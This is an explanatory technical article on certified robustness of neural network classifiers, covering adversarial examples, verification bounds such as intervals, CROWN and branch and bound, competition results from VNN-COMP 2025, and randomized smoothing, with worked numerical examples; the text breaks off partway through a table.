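# The computational cost of certified neural networks, and whether their efficiency gap to uncertified models persists

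## What a certificate guarantees and where its cost is paid

A certified neural network supplies, along with its output, a computed proof that the output has some stated property. This proof is called a certificate. Most research concerns classifiers, which assign an input such as a photograph to one of a fixed set of classes. The property is usually stability, meaning that no change to the input below a certain size can alter the predicted class. An uncertified model provides no such proof, however well it does in tests. Certification requires more computation, reduces accuracy, or both, and researchers disagree about whether these drawbacks are permanent.

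### How a small change flips a prediction

A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest. A typical photograph has about 150,000 pixel values, all of which affect the scores. Suppose, for simplicity, that one score is a weighted sum of these values, with weights of about 0.01 in magnitude. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, shifting each one by 0.01 in the direction that matches the sign of its weight raises the score by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 15. Hardly any viewer would notice the change to the image, but 15 may be far more than the winning class's lead. Inputs altered this way are called adversarial examples. They rarely occur by chance because the effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out.

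Deep networks are just as vulnerable as weighted sums to small changes in their input. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) plots the margin (the lead of the correct class over its closest rival) of a standard image classifier, ResNet-56, around one picture from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs. The margin was 10.2 at the picture and fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the change is spread evenly, a distance of 0.07 changes each of the picture's 3,072 values by about a third of one brightness step.

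An engineer can measure a network's empirical robustness by attacking it and counting how often the prediction holds. The result depends on the attacks she tried, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep-learning theory, points out that a stronger attack can overturn it. A certificate covers every change up to the stated size, including those nobody has thought of yet.

### The simplest case, with numbers

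Let f(x) be the class that a network predicts for input x. A certificate at radius r is a proof that f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within distance r of x, and the certified radius is the largest r for which the proof succeeds. Two measures of distance are common: Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared changes, measures the overall change, while maximum distance is the largest change to any single pixel. Equal radii under the two measures are not comparable.

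For a linear classifier with two classes the proof is short. The classifier computes a score w·x + b, from a vector of weights w and a constant b, and answers with the sign of the score. Its certified radius in Euclidean distance is

R = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖,

the size of the score divided by the norm (the length) of the weight vector. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, credit the derivation to a 2019 paper by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter.

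If w = (3, 4), which has norm 5, and b = −5, then the input (3, 2) has a score of 9 + 8 − 5 = 12 and a radius of R = 12/5 = 2.4. Changing the input by δ changes the score by w·δ, which is at most 5 times the length of δ in magnitude, so reducing the score from 12 to zero takes a change of length at least 2.4. A step of that length in the direction opposite to w is enough, since it leads to (1.56, 0.08), where the score is zero. Doubling w and b doubles the score to 24 and the norm to 10 but leaves the radius at 2.4, so a high score alone does not indicate stability.

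The limit on w·δ makes this radius sound, meaning that no input inside it changes class. The step to (1.56, 0.08) shows that the radius is also complete, because some inputs just beyond it do change class. For deep networks, a complete method either proves stability or finds a counterexample, but its running time can grow exponentially. Designers therefore often keep soundness and give up completeness. A stable input can then fail the check, and how often this happens depends on tightness, which is how close the proved bound is to the true value.

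Here is the same classifier on a test set of five inputs.

| Input | Score | Certified radius | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | 12 | 2.4 | right |
| (2, 1) | 5 | 1.0 | right |
| (0, 0) | −5 | 1.0 | right |
| (1.2, 0.6) | 1 | 0.2 | right |
| (1, 3) | 10 | 2.0 | wrong |

The network's clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs it classifies correctly, is 80%. Certified accuracy is meaningless without a stated radius, because it counts only inputs that are both correctly classified and proved stable at that radius. For this network, it is 60% at radius 0.5 and 20% at radius 1.5.

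The last row matters most for anyone who relies on certificates, because the prediction at (1, 3) is wrong but its certificate is still valid. The certificate proves only that the prediction is stable. Valid certificates for wrong answers are common in practice. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) applied randomized smoothing, a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input, to photographs from the ImageNet benchmark. At a Euclidean radius of 0.14, they certified 70.06% of the images, but certified accuracy, the share both certified and correctly classified, was 56.08%. About 14% of the images therefore had a certificate for a wrong answer.

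Some certificates guarantee less than the definition above. Those from randomized smoothing rely on sampling, so they hold only with a chosen high probability, though each is still a pointwise guarantee, meaning that it applies to a specific input. Zargarbashi and colleagues propose a substitute that requires less computation but gives only a marginal guarantee. On average, the check wrongly approves at most, say, 5% of future inputs, with no guarantee about any particular one. Certificates also depend on software that implements the proof correctly. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, found soundness errors in both the design and the code of earlier certifiers. According to Brau and colleagues, one of the paper's demonstrations used a network with certificates at radius 1.58 for 98.42% of a test set of handwritten digits, but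 the team also found adversarial examples inside that radius.

### Before, after and during use

In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) distinguish three activities, all called certification, that happen at different times and allow very different amounts of computation.

Certified training minimises a quantity that includes, directly or indirectly, a worst-case bound on the error over all small changes to an input. This steers the weights towards values that make the network easy to certify. The bound has to be quick to compute because training recalculates it over thousands of batches of data.

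Certification after training measures a finished network's certified accuracy on a held-out test set. Slow methods are acceptable because nobody is waiting for an answer, but an input counts as uncertified if the method runs out of time on it. Mangal and colleagues prove that certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack of the stated radius, provided that inputs of different classes lie at least two radii apart and their true labels are stable. Certified accuracy is a statistic about the network, and it doesn't show whether the prediction on a particular new input is robust.

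Certification at inference time means running the check on each input the system receives in use. If the check fails, the system withholds its answer or calls in a human. An attacker may already have altered the input, but if the alteration was smaller than r, the original lies within r of the altered version. A certificate at the altered version therefore proves that the original would have received the same class. An attacker can still make the check fail, which makes the system less useful.

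Mangal and colleagues argue that certification is worthwhile mainly when combined with certified training, because proofs are slow for networks trained without it. They cite a 2021 competition in which leading methods needed up to five minutes per input to settle at most 80% of the cases on a small network, which is too slow for a system that must respond immediately.

### Four places where the cost can fall

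*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) expresses training time per batch in units of T, the time ordinary training takes. Interval bound propagation, which pushes a lower and an upper limit for every value through the network, takes 2T. Several newer methods combine it with a simulated attack of M steps and take (M + 2)T. One of the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments used eight steps, which by this count takes 10T, plus a pass through a second, previously trained network. The increase is much smaller relative to adversarial training, which teaches a network on attacked inputs and yields no certificates. Adversarial training already takes (M + 1)T, so for a developer who uses it, switching to one of the newer methods adds only T per batch.

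Certifying a fixed set of test images is a one-off job. In the same experiment, it took three days, while training took a little over seven hours. (In an easy setting with handwritten digits, the proofs took under 13 minutes.) Other one-off work serves every later input. For example, an engineer can bound a network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can amplify a change in its input, offline and reuse the bound indefinitely. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes a competing method that certifies a CIFAR-10 image in 0.4 seconds and an ImageNet image in 6.2, but only after as much as 4,200 seconds of training an auxiliary model and 180 to 190 hours of preparing its training targets. Spread over a million inputs, 190 hours adds about 0.7 seconds to each, but over a thousand inputs it adds more than eleven minutes to each.

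The computation needed to certify an input is usually measured in forward passes, each of which is one evaluation of the network on one input. Zargarbashi and colleagues used 2,000 passes per image for randomized smoothing, 50 to choose the class and 1,950 to certify it. By contrast, Lipschitz networks have an architecture that limits their sensitivity to input changes, and *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) describes their certificates as adding nothing to prediction time.

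Melis and colleagues found that certifiably trained networks had lower clean accuracy than adversarially trained networks of identical architecture. On CIFAR-10, when each pixel value could change by up to 2/255, clean accuracy was 79.21% for the certifiably trained network and 88.67% for the adversarially trained one. At 8/255, the figures were 53.69% and 73.55%. The certifiably trained networks reached certified accuracies of 65.08% at 2/255 and 35.84% at 8/255. For the adversarially trained networks, the team estimated certified accuracy at roughly zero because the verifier could not reach a result on any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Ten images is a small sample, but the difference in certified accuracy is large.

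Researchers disagree about whether some such loss is unavoidable. *From Approximation to Emergence* presents a theorem in which it is. In the theorem's setting, the input has many features, each only weakly related to the class, and averaging them gives high accuracy. A small change can corrupt these features, so any robust classifier has to ignore them and make more mistakes on clean inputs. Mangal and colleagues object that an earlier construction of this kind lets inputs of different classes lie arbitrarily close together, or even coincide, so that the right answer is itself unstable there. If the classes are at least two radii apart, as they appear to be in standard image datasets, a classifier that is both perfectly accurate and stable must exist. The objection seems right, but as Mangal and colleagues concede, a classifier can exist without anyone knowing how to train it. The losses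 that Melis and colleagues measured are those of current methods.

### Measuring the gap

Running time alone is a poor measure of the burden of certification, because a method can save time by giving up something else, such as accuracy. The linear classifier is the extreme case. Its certificate takes one division per input, but it can separate classes only by a straight boundary. If (0, 0) and (1, 1) are in one class and (0, 1) and (1, 0) are in the other, no linear classifier gets more than three of the four right.

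Real networks show a milder version of this. Zargarbashi and colleagues list a Lipschitz network next to their result for randomized smoothing. It certifies an ImageNet image in a single pass and runs 2,000 times faster, but its certified accuracy is 35.0%, against 56.08% for smoothing. The two figures come from different architectures, and the Lipschitz figure is copied from an earlier publication, so the 21-point gap doesn't cleanly measure how much accuracy is lost in exchange for speed. It is enough to show that comparing only the number of passes leaves out a large difference in certified accuracy.

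The efficiency gap is a fairer measure. It can be expressed as the extra computation a certified model needs to match an uncertified model's accuracy, or as the accuracy it gives up at equal computation. If accuracy is plotted against computation for each type of model, the first is the horizontal distance between the curves and the second is the vertical distance. Where the curves flatten out, a vertical distance of only two or three points may take an enormous amount of computation to make up, and making it up is impossible if the certified curve levels off below the target accuracy.

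The losses of 9.46 and 19.86 points in the CIFAR-10 comparison are vertical, because networks of identical architecture take the same time to make a plain prediction. They don't include the extra computation needed for the proofs. They are also measured against adversarially trained networks, which tend to have lower clean accuracy than ordinary ones, so the loss relative to an ordinary network is probably greater.

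Researchers hold three views about where the efficiency gap comes from and whether it can close. The first is that the extra computation is unavoidable, because a proof about a trained network has to bound its behaviour on a whole region of inputs, which is hard by any method. Advocates of randomized smoothing hold that an operator can certify any model by running it many times. Designers of Lipschitz networks hold that the right architecture can remove the extra computation.

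## The view that the cost is inherent in proving bounds on a trained network

The view that certification inherently requires heavy computation starts from the number of inputs a proof has to cover. The region around an input usually contains infinitely many points, and restricting pixels to whole brightness steps still leaves too many to test one by one. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture can stay the same or move one step up or down, the picture has 3^3072 variants, a number with 1,466 digits. A verifier, which is software that looks for a proof, therefore has to compute with whole sets of inputs.

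For a linear classifier this is easy, and the certificate took one division. Most deep networks alternate linear layers with a simple nonlinear step, often ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If the input to a ReLU keeps the same sign throughout the region, that neuron is linear there. The difficulty comes from undecided neurons, whose input can have either sign within the region. With N undecided neurons there may be as many as 2^N combinations of signs, and the network can follow a different linear formula for each one.

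A verifier can avoid working through the combinations by replacing the exact set of possible values with a simpler set that contains it. Simpler sets take little computation but give loose bounds, and tightening the bounds takes more. On this view, better algorithms can improve that trade-off but cannot remove it.

### Intervals and lines on a network with two neurons

Suppose a system is safe as long as the output of its network, y = 2 ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 0.5), stays above −0.6 for every x between −1 and 1. The network has one input and two neurons, so its output is easy to graph. The output is zero up to x = −0.5, falls to −0.5 at x = 0 and climbs to 0.5 at x = 1. The minimum is −0.5, so the system is safe. A network with thousands of inputs can't be graphed this way, so a verifier has to calculate the answer.

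Interval bounds take the least computation. Here ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1. The sum x + 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 1.5, so ReLU(x + 0.5) lies between 0 and 1.5. The lowest y that these limits allow is 2 × 0 − 1.5 = −1.5. That bound is sound but far too low, because the calculation treats the two neurons as independent even though both depend on the same x. It combines a value that the first neuron takes only when x is zero or less with a value that the second takes only at x = 1.

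In a larger network, suppose a layer has weights W and constants b, and its input intervals have midpoints c and half-widths r. Its output intervals then have midpoints Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the entries of W. Computing both takes two matrix products per layer instead of the one in an ordinary evaluation, so interval bounds take about as much computation as two forward passes. Designers can also construct networks on which interval bounds are tight, but the bounds are rarely tight on ordinary trained networks.

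A linear relaxation retains more of the dependence on x by enclosing each undecided ReLU between two straight lines. If the neuron's input ranges from l (negative) to u (positive), the upper line rises from 0 at l to u at u, with slope u/(u − l). The lower line passes through the origin and can have any slope α from 0 to 1. A lower bound on y takes the lower line for ReLU(x), which has a positive weight, and the upper line for ReLU(x + 0.5), which has a negative one. The upper line is 0.75(x + 1), so

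y ≥ 2αx − 0.75(x + 1) = (2α − 0.75)x − 0.75.

The right-hand side is a straight line in x, and its lowest value for x between −1 and 1 is −0.75 − |2α − 0.75|. This bound depends heavily on the slope α. Setting α = 1 gives −2, which is worse than the interval bound of −1.5, and α = 0 gives the same value as the interval bound. The best choice, α = 0.375, cancels x and gives −0.75, which is still too low to prove that y stays above −0.6.

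Much of the progress in this family of methods has come from better slopes. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced Fast-Lin, which makes the two lines parallel. In the example, this means α = 0.5 and a bound of −1. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) generalised Fast-Lin to CROWN, which lets the two slopes differ and chooses them neuron by neuron. The paper reports certified radii up to 26% larger than Fast-Lin's at a comparable speed, and CROWN also handles smooth alternatives to ReLU. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent, repeatedly moving them in whichever direction raises the bound. In the example, this would move α from 0.5 towards 0.375. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition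 (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the report on an annual contest between verifiers, describes α-CROWN as part of the winning entry.

CROWN works backwards from the output, replacing ReLUs with lines layer by layer until the bound is a formula in the input alone. For a single output, this takes about as much work as one forward pass if the limits l and u are already known for every hidden neuron. Finding those limits takes more work, since each hidden neuron needs its own backward calculation. In a network with m layers of n neurons each, the total is roughly n(m − 1)/2 forward passes, or about a thousand for three layers of 1,024. A graphics processor can do many of these calculations at once. Zhang and colleagues bounded a network of over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on a single processor core. Optimising the slopes repeats the calculation at every step, so 20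 steps take at least 20 times as much computation as one bound.

### The price of tightness in 2018

Instead of choosing slopes, a verifier can give all the lines to a linear-programming solver, which finds the best bound they jointly allow. On the small example, the solver would return −0.75. Weng and colleagues compared this approach with Fast-Lin on a handwritten-digit network with two layers of 1,024 neurons. They measured the radius, in maximum distance, within which each method could prove that no change would turn the predicted digit into the second most likely one. Averaged over 100 images, Fast-Lin certified a radius of 0.02256 in 127 milliseconds, and linear programming certified 0.02493 in 19.3 seconds. Fast-Lin's radius was about 9.5% smaller but took less than a hundredth of the time. The solver was impractical for networks with more than about 4,000 neurons.

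The bounds that take less compute do well on those figures, but the figures compare two relaxations, and both can be far from the true radius. Attacks provide an upper limit, because the smallest change that an attack finds is at least as large as the true radius. The true radius therefore lies between the certified radius and the attack's result. The same experiments allow a comparison of the certified radius with the attack's result at three depths.

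| Layers of 1,024 neurons | Radius certified by Fast-Lin | Smallest change found by attack | Ratio | Fast-Lin's time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0226 | 0.0856 | 3.8 | 0.13 s |
| 3 | 0.0183 | 0.1037 | 5.7 | 1.20 s |
| 4 | 0.0072 | 0.0864 | 12.1 | 1.90 s |

The ratio triples between two layers and four, because each layer starts from the loose bounds of the one before and adds more looseness. Most of the ratio probably comes from this looseness in the certificate, though weak attacks could account for part of it. On networks small enough to compute the true radius exactly, the attacks came within about 6% of it at two layers and 13% at three.

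Those exact answers came from Reluplex, a complete verifier published in 2017, and took far longer to compute. On a digit classifier with two layers of 20 neurons, Reluplex took 134 seconds per image. Adding a third layer of 20 neurons raised this more than a hundredfold, to 4.7 hours, while Fast-Lin's time rose from about 3 to 5.6 milliseconds. Reluplex's radius was between two and three times Fast-Lin's on both networks.

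### The limit on relaxing one neuron at a time

Refining the lines cannot raise the lower bound on y above −0.75 in the two-neuron example. If a is the value of ReLU(x) and b is the value of ReLU(x + 0.5), then the true values at x = 0 are a = 0 and b = 0.5. The second neuron's enclosure allows b to be as high as 0.75 there, so the combination a = 0, b = 0.75 satisfies the restrictions on both neurons and makes y equal to −0.75. No lines can exclude this combination, because each enclosure is already the smallest convex set (one without dents) that contains the ReLU's graph. Hadi Salman and colleagues showed in 2019 that a similar limit applies to all methods that relax each neuron separately, including Fast-Lin and CROWN. None of them can give tighter bounds than the linear program that uses the smallest convex enclosure of every neuron. When Salman's team solved that program on trained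 networks, a substantial gap remained between the robustness it certified and the true robustness.

One way past the barrier is to restrict neurons jointly. Raising the input of a ReLU by 0.5 raises its output by at most 0.5, so b ≤ a + 0.5. No restriction on a or b alone contains this fact. Adding it gives

y = 2a − b ≥ 2a − (a + 0.5) = a − 0.5 ≥ −0.5,

which is the exact minimum. Choosing the useful inequalities is the hard part in a real network. A layer of 1,024 neurons has 523,776 pairs, before anyone considers groups of three or more or neurons in different layers, and every added inequality makes the bound slower to compute.

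Recent verifiers therefore add joint inequalities selectively. The winning entry in the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN, builds on two such methods, GCP-CROWN from 2022 and BICCOS from 2024. Both add cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that exclude impossible combinations like a = 0, b = 0.75. BICCOS infers its cutting planes from cases the verifier has already worked through. Semidefinite programming takes more computation, but it also restricts products of neuron values, which captures how pairs of neurons vary together. Maleki and Adibi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, describe it as the tightest of the convex relaxations but too computationally demanding to apply unmodified to deep networks. They also describe a hybrid, SDP-CROWN, that adds some of these restrictions to CROWN's backward calculation and still works on deep networks.

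### Branch and bound

The other way past the barrier is branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases. If a linear relaxation fails to settle the claim, the verifier picks an undecided neuron and separates the inputs that make it inactive from those that make it active. The neuron is exactly linear in each case, so it no longer needs an enclosure, and the limits on other neurons often tighten too. The verifier then bounds each case, drops those where the claim now holds, and splits the rest again.

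In the example, one split at x = 0 is enough to prove that y stays above −0.6. When x is negative or zero, ReLU(x) is zero and x + 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The upper line for the second neuron becomes 0.5(x + 1), so y ≥ −0.5(x + 1), which is at least −0.5. When x is positive or zero, both neurons are active and y = x − 0.5, which is also at least −0.5. None of the other calculations that relax each neuron separately proves that y stays above −0.6.

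| Method | Proved lower bound on y | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −1.5 | about two forward passes |
| Lines with Fast-Lin's slope | −1 | one backward calculation, given the limits on each neuron |
| Lines with the best slope | −0.75 | one backward calculation per optimisation step |
| Lines after one split at x = 0 | −0.5 | the backward calculation on two subproblems |

Splitting also works with interval bounds, but proving the claim then takes at least four pieces, for instance with cuts at 0.09, 0.27 and 0.6, whereas linear bounds need only two. The choice of bound therefore determines whether the proof involves many subproblems that each take little computation or fewer that each take more.

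Branch and bound is complete, so if asked whether y stays above −0.4, it would eventually test x = 0 and return it as a counterexample. However, each split can double the number of subproblems, so 300 undecided neurons allow up to 2^300, or about 10^90. Good verifiers settle most branches long before every neuron is decided. The β in α,β-CROWN refers to a technique that includes the condition defining each case (such as "this neuron is active") in the fast backward calculation, so that a graphics processor can bound many subproblems together. α,β-CROWN's developers report that a method they added in 2025 for discarding parts of subproblems more than halved the running time on proofs that a neural controller keeps a physical system stable.

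### What NP-completeness does and does not establish

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues, who developed Reluplex, gave a reason to doubt that the exponential number of cases is only a weakness of current algorithms. As Weng and colleagues recount, Katz's team proved that verifying a ReLU network, which means deciding whether a region contains a counterexample, is NP-complete. Checking a counterexample takes one forward pass, but finding one, or showing that none exists, is as hard as solving any other problem whose solutions are quick to check. No known algorithm solves all such problems in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, a conjecture written P ≠ NP.

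Proofs of this kind encode a known hard problem in a network. One such problem is a logic puzzle with yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", where the question is whether some assignment meets all of them. If 1 stands for yes and 0 for no, a single neuron can test that condition, because ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃) equals 1 when the condition fails and 0 when it holds. Network inputs can also be fractions, which the encoding has to rule out. It can do so with the expression ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive everywhere in between. One output of the network can count the failed conditions, and another can sum this expression over all the inputs. For inputs between 0 and 1, the puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes both outputs zero. A verifier that was fast and complete on every network could therefore solve every such puzzle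 quickly.

Approximating the certified radius is also hard. Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a certified radius within a factor of about ln n of the true one, where n is the number of neurons and distance is the sum of the absolute changes to the input. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9. Fast-Lin and CROWN run in polynomial time, so on some networks the radii they certify must be much smaller than the true ones.

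Both theorems concern the worst case, so they rule out a method that is fast on every network. They don't show how often a network trained to recognise road signs is as hard to verify as a logic puzzle is to solve. They also describe how running time grows with network size, which is little help in predicting the time needed at any particular size. A developer can choose which networks to verify and can train them to be easy to verify, for example by keeping the number of undecided neurons low.

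The 2025 competition included a small test on networks designed to be hard to verify. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester encoded 100 random logic puzzles in them, half of them solvable, with up to 100 variables. Three of the seven verifiers got all 100 right, so a problem from an NP-complete family can still be manageable at moderate size. A fourth, PyRAT, solved all 50 solvable puzzles but proved only 9 of the other 50 unsolvable. Finding one counterexample can be much easier than ruling out all of them, as a certificate requires.

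### What verifiers settled in 2025

Verifiers now handle networks far larger than those of 2018. Kaulen and colleagues report that seven teams competed on 16 main benchmarks in the 2025 competition. The rules capped each benchmark's total time allowance at six hours, which left 20 seconds per case on one benchmark and about 100 on several others. Teams chose between machines of equal cost, and α,β-CROWN ran on one with a single graphics processor. Its results on six of the benchmarks were as follows.

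| Benchmark | Parameters | Input values | Proved | Disproved | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| Malware classification | 0.1 to 1.5 million | about 4,000 | 131 | 19 | 0 |
| Indoor objects under tiny camera movements | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 94 | 5 | 1 |
| Small images, networks trained in three ways | 0.6 or 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 22 | 131 | 27 |
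| CIFAR-100, photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 |

The first row is evidence against the idea that verifying a given network takes a fixed amount of computation. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 networks with 300 neurons each that advise pilots on avoiding collisions, and it has served as a test since Reluplex. The original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2025, three verifiers settled all 186 cases within a limit of 116 seconds per case. Faster hardware contributed, but so did better bounds and better splitting.

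The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The networks for indoor objects are the largest in the table, yet only one of their 100 cases remained unsettled. In that benchmark the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre, so the verifier has to cover only a tiny region. The small-image networks have at most 1.1 million parameters, but α,β-CROWN left 15% of their cases unsettled. Some of these networks had only standard training, and the benchmark's proposers deliberately set a short time limit.

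In the CIFAR-100 benchmark, which is closest to ordinary image recognition, 35.5% of cases remained open. The share of all test images left open would be smaller, because the proposers had removed every image that plain CROWN could certify. But they had also used CROWN in training the networks, which should make them easier to verify than ordinary ones. The time limit was 100 seconds per image, which is enough for 20,000 forward passes if each takes five milliseconds. That is ten times as many as randomized smoothing used on ImageNet in the experiment by Zargarbashi and colleagues.

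Another verifier, NNV, reported proofs for 190 of the same 200 cases, but at least 19 of these conflict with the results from α,β-CROWN, which reported counterexamples for 29 of the 200. NNV includes a statistical method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the difference. When the organisers recalculated the results with a small allowance for rounding error in the counterexamples, they counted 19 incorrect answers from NNV across the main benchmarks.

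Some networks entered VNN-COMP only in a reduced form. For a benchmark on vision transformers, a type of network common in current image models, the proposers cut the design to two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters because transformers are difficult to verify. The resulting models classified 59.78% and 62.21% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. For an object-detection benchmark, they replaced the main part of the network with a much smaller one. Making these networks easier to verify reduced their size and quality, which a table of settled cases does not show.

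### Settling the easy inputs first

Defenders of verification accept the worst-case argument above but reply that inputs differ in difficulty, so a verifier can reserve its most computationally demanding methods for the inputs that need them. In the two-neuron example, the method needed likewise depends on the safety threshold. If safety required only that y stay above −2, intervals would prove it in two forward passes. A threshold of −0.8 requires lines with a good slope, and only a threshold between −0.75 and −0.5 requires a split or a joint inequality.

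Maleki and Adibi turn this into a general procedure called Cascading Robustness Verification. It runs several incomplete verifiers, starting with the one that needs the least computation, and stops as soon as one certifies the input. The combination is sound because each verifier is sound. A single success is therefore enough to certify the input, while a failure shows only that one bound was too loose. Within a computationally demanding stage, the procedure adds restrictions a few at a time and checks after each addition whether the proof succeeds. A faster variant keeps only the restrictions that matter most, but certifies slightly fewer inputs.

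In Maleki and Adibi's main example, on images of handwritten digits, a fast verifier based on linear programming certified 14% of the images. A slower one based on semidefinite programming certified 22% on its own in 156 minutes. The cascade certified 36% in 72 minutes. No method could have certified more than 48%. Across their experiments, they report that the cascade cut running time by up to about 90%.

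The increase from 22% to 36% is surprising because a tighter, slower verifier should certify everything that a looser, faster one does. Maleki and Adibi explain that the slower verifier often fails to converge and so returns no usable bound for some inputs. The cascade therefore gains accuracy partly by compensating for these failures, and it would gain less if the slower verifier always converged. The time saving is also larger than expected. If every image took the slower verifier equally long, skipping 14% of them would reduce 156 minutes only to about 134. The images that the faster verifier settled may have been unusually slow for the other one, or other parts of the procedure may have saved the time.

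In general, the time a cascade can save depends on how many inputs its fast stage settles. If the fast stage takes time c₁ per input, the slow stage takes c₂, and the fast stage settles a share p of inputs, the average time per input is c₁ + (1 − p)c₂. With the 2018 timings of 127 milliseconds and 19.3 seconds, settling 90% of inputs in the fast stage would reduce the average to about 2.1 seconds, with almost all of that time spent on the remaining 10%.

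Inputs that are not stable are a particular problem because they go through every stage of verification even though no sound verifier can certify them. At least 52% of the digits in Maleki and Adibi's illustration were not stable. The usual remedy is to run a quick attack first, as NNV does, and attempt a proof only if the attack finds no counterexample. The CIFAR-100 benchmark approximates the set of inputs that remain after a quick attack and a quick proof have both failed, since its proposers removed the images that plain CROWN could certify and kept only a minority with known counterexamples. The best verifier of 2025 left more than a third of the benchmark's cases unsettled after 100 seconds each.

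## The view that any model can be certified by paying for repeated runs

Randomized smoothing takes a majority vote of a network's predictions on many noisy copies of an input. It never computes with a whole region of inputs, so it avoids the difficulty that stops verifiers from handling large networks. A more lopsided vote gives a larger certified radius. The method works on networks of any size and architecture and needs only their predictions, so it also works on a model available only through an online interface.

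Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the version of the guarantee that most later work uses. Two earlier teams had proved smaller radii for the same procedure. Cohen and colleagues doubted that anyone could analyse the decision boundaries of a large network directly. Smoothing makes this unnecessary because the certificate applies to the vote over noisy copies rather than to the network's answer on a single clean copy, so the network itself may be as fragile as before.

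### From a vote to a radius

Call the original network f the base classifier. To make a noisy copy of an input x, the operator adds to each pixel value an independent random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g answers with the class that f is most likely to return on such a copy. If f returns that class with probability p, and p is above one half, then g gives the same answer at every input within Euclidean distance

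R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Φ⁻¹(p) is 0 at p = 0.5, about 1 at 0.84, 2 at 0.977 and 3 at 0.9987. With σ = 0.5, a class that wins 84% of the votes has a radius of about 0.5. The full theorem gives a slightly larger radius, (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), where q is the probability of the runner-up. This reduces to the simpler formula when q is 1 − p, its largest possible value.

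The guarantee holds because the noisy copies of two nearby inputs overlap heavily. An attacker who changes x by δ shifts all the copies by δ, and a small shift can take only a limited share of the votes away from the winner. Cohen and colleagues showed that, among all base classifiers that give the winner probability p at x, a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to δ loses the most votes. The winner's probability under that classifier falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), and under every other it is at least as high. It therefore stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

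For a linear classifier, the formula gives the exact radius. For example, the classifier with w = (3, 4) and b = −5 has a score of 12 at (3, 2) and a true radius of 2.4. Noise with σ = 1 gives the score a standard deviation of 5, so the score stays positive with probability Φ(12/5) = 0.9918, and R = 2.4. With σ = 2 the probability drops to Φ(12/10) = 0.885, but R is still 2 × 1.2 = 2.4. For other networks, the true radius of the vote may be larger than R, but nobody can prove a larger one from p alone.

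The theorem assumes nothing about f, but it requires Gaussian noise with the same σ at every input the attacker can reach, and it measures changes in Euclidean distance. Zargarbashi and colleagues add that the attacker may know the network's weights but must not know the noise in advance, so the operator draws fresh noise for every query.

### Estimating the probability

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a deep network, so the operator estimates it in two stages. The first stage runs the model on a small number of noisy copies of the input (100 in the 2019 experiments) and picks the most common class. The second runs it on a much larger number n of fresh copies (100,000 in the same experiments) and counts the votes for that class. Reusing the first votes would tend to overestimate p, because the class was chosen for having the most of them.

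The operator uses the count to compute a lower limit on p that is correct with probability at least 1 − α, then puts this limit into the formula for R. If the limit is not above one half, the procedure abstains. Cohen and colleagues set α = 0.001, so each input has at most a one in a thousand chance of receiving a radius that is too large. Over 50,000 images, an average of up to 50 radii could be too large.

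### How the number of runs limits the radius

Suppose all n votes go to the same class. The true p could still be below 1, since a class with probability p wins every vote with probability pⁿ. Values of p for which pⁿ is less than α are too unlikely to have produced this result, and the smallest value that remains is α^(1/n). The largest radius that n runs can certify is therefore

R = σ Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)),

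even if the base classifier gives the same answer everywhere and the true radius is infinite. The table shows this limit for α = 0.001, along with the radius for an input on which 99% of the votes agree.

| Runs | Lower limit on p if all votes agree | Radius if all agree | Radius if 99% agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9333 | 1.50σ | 1.35σ |
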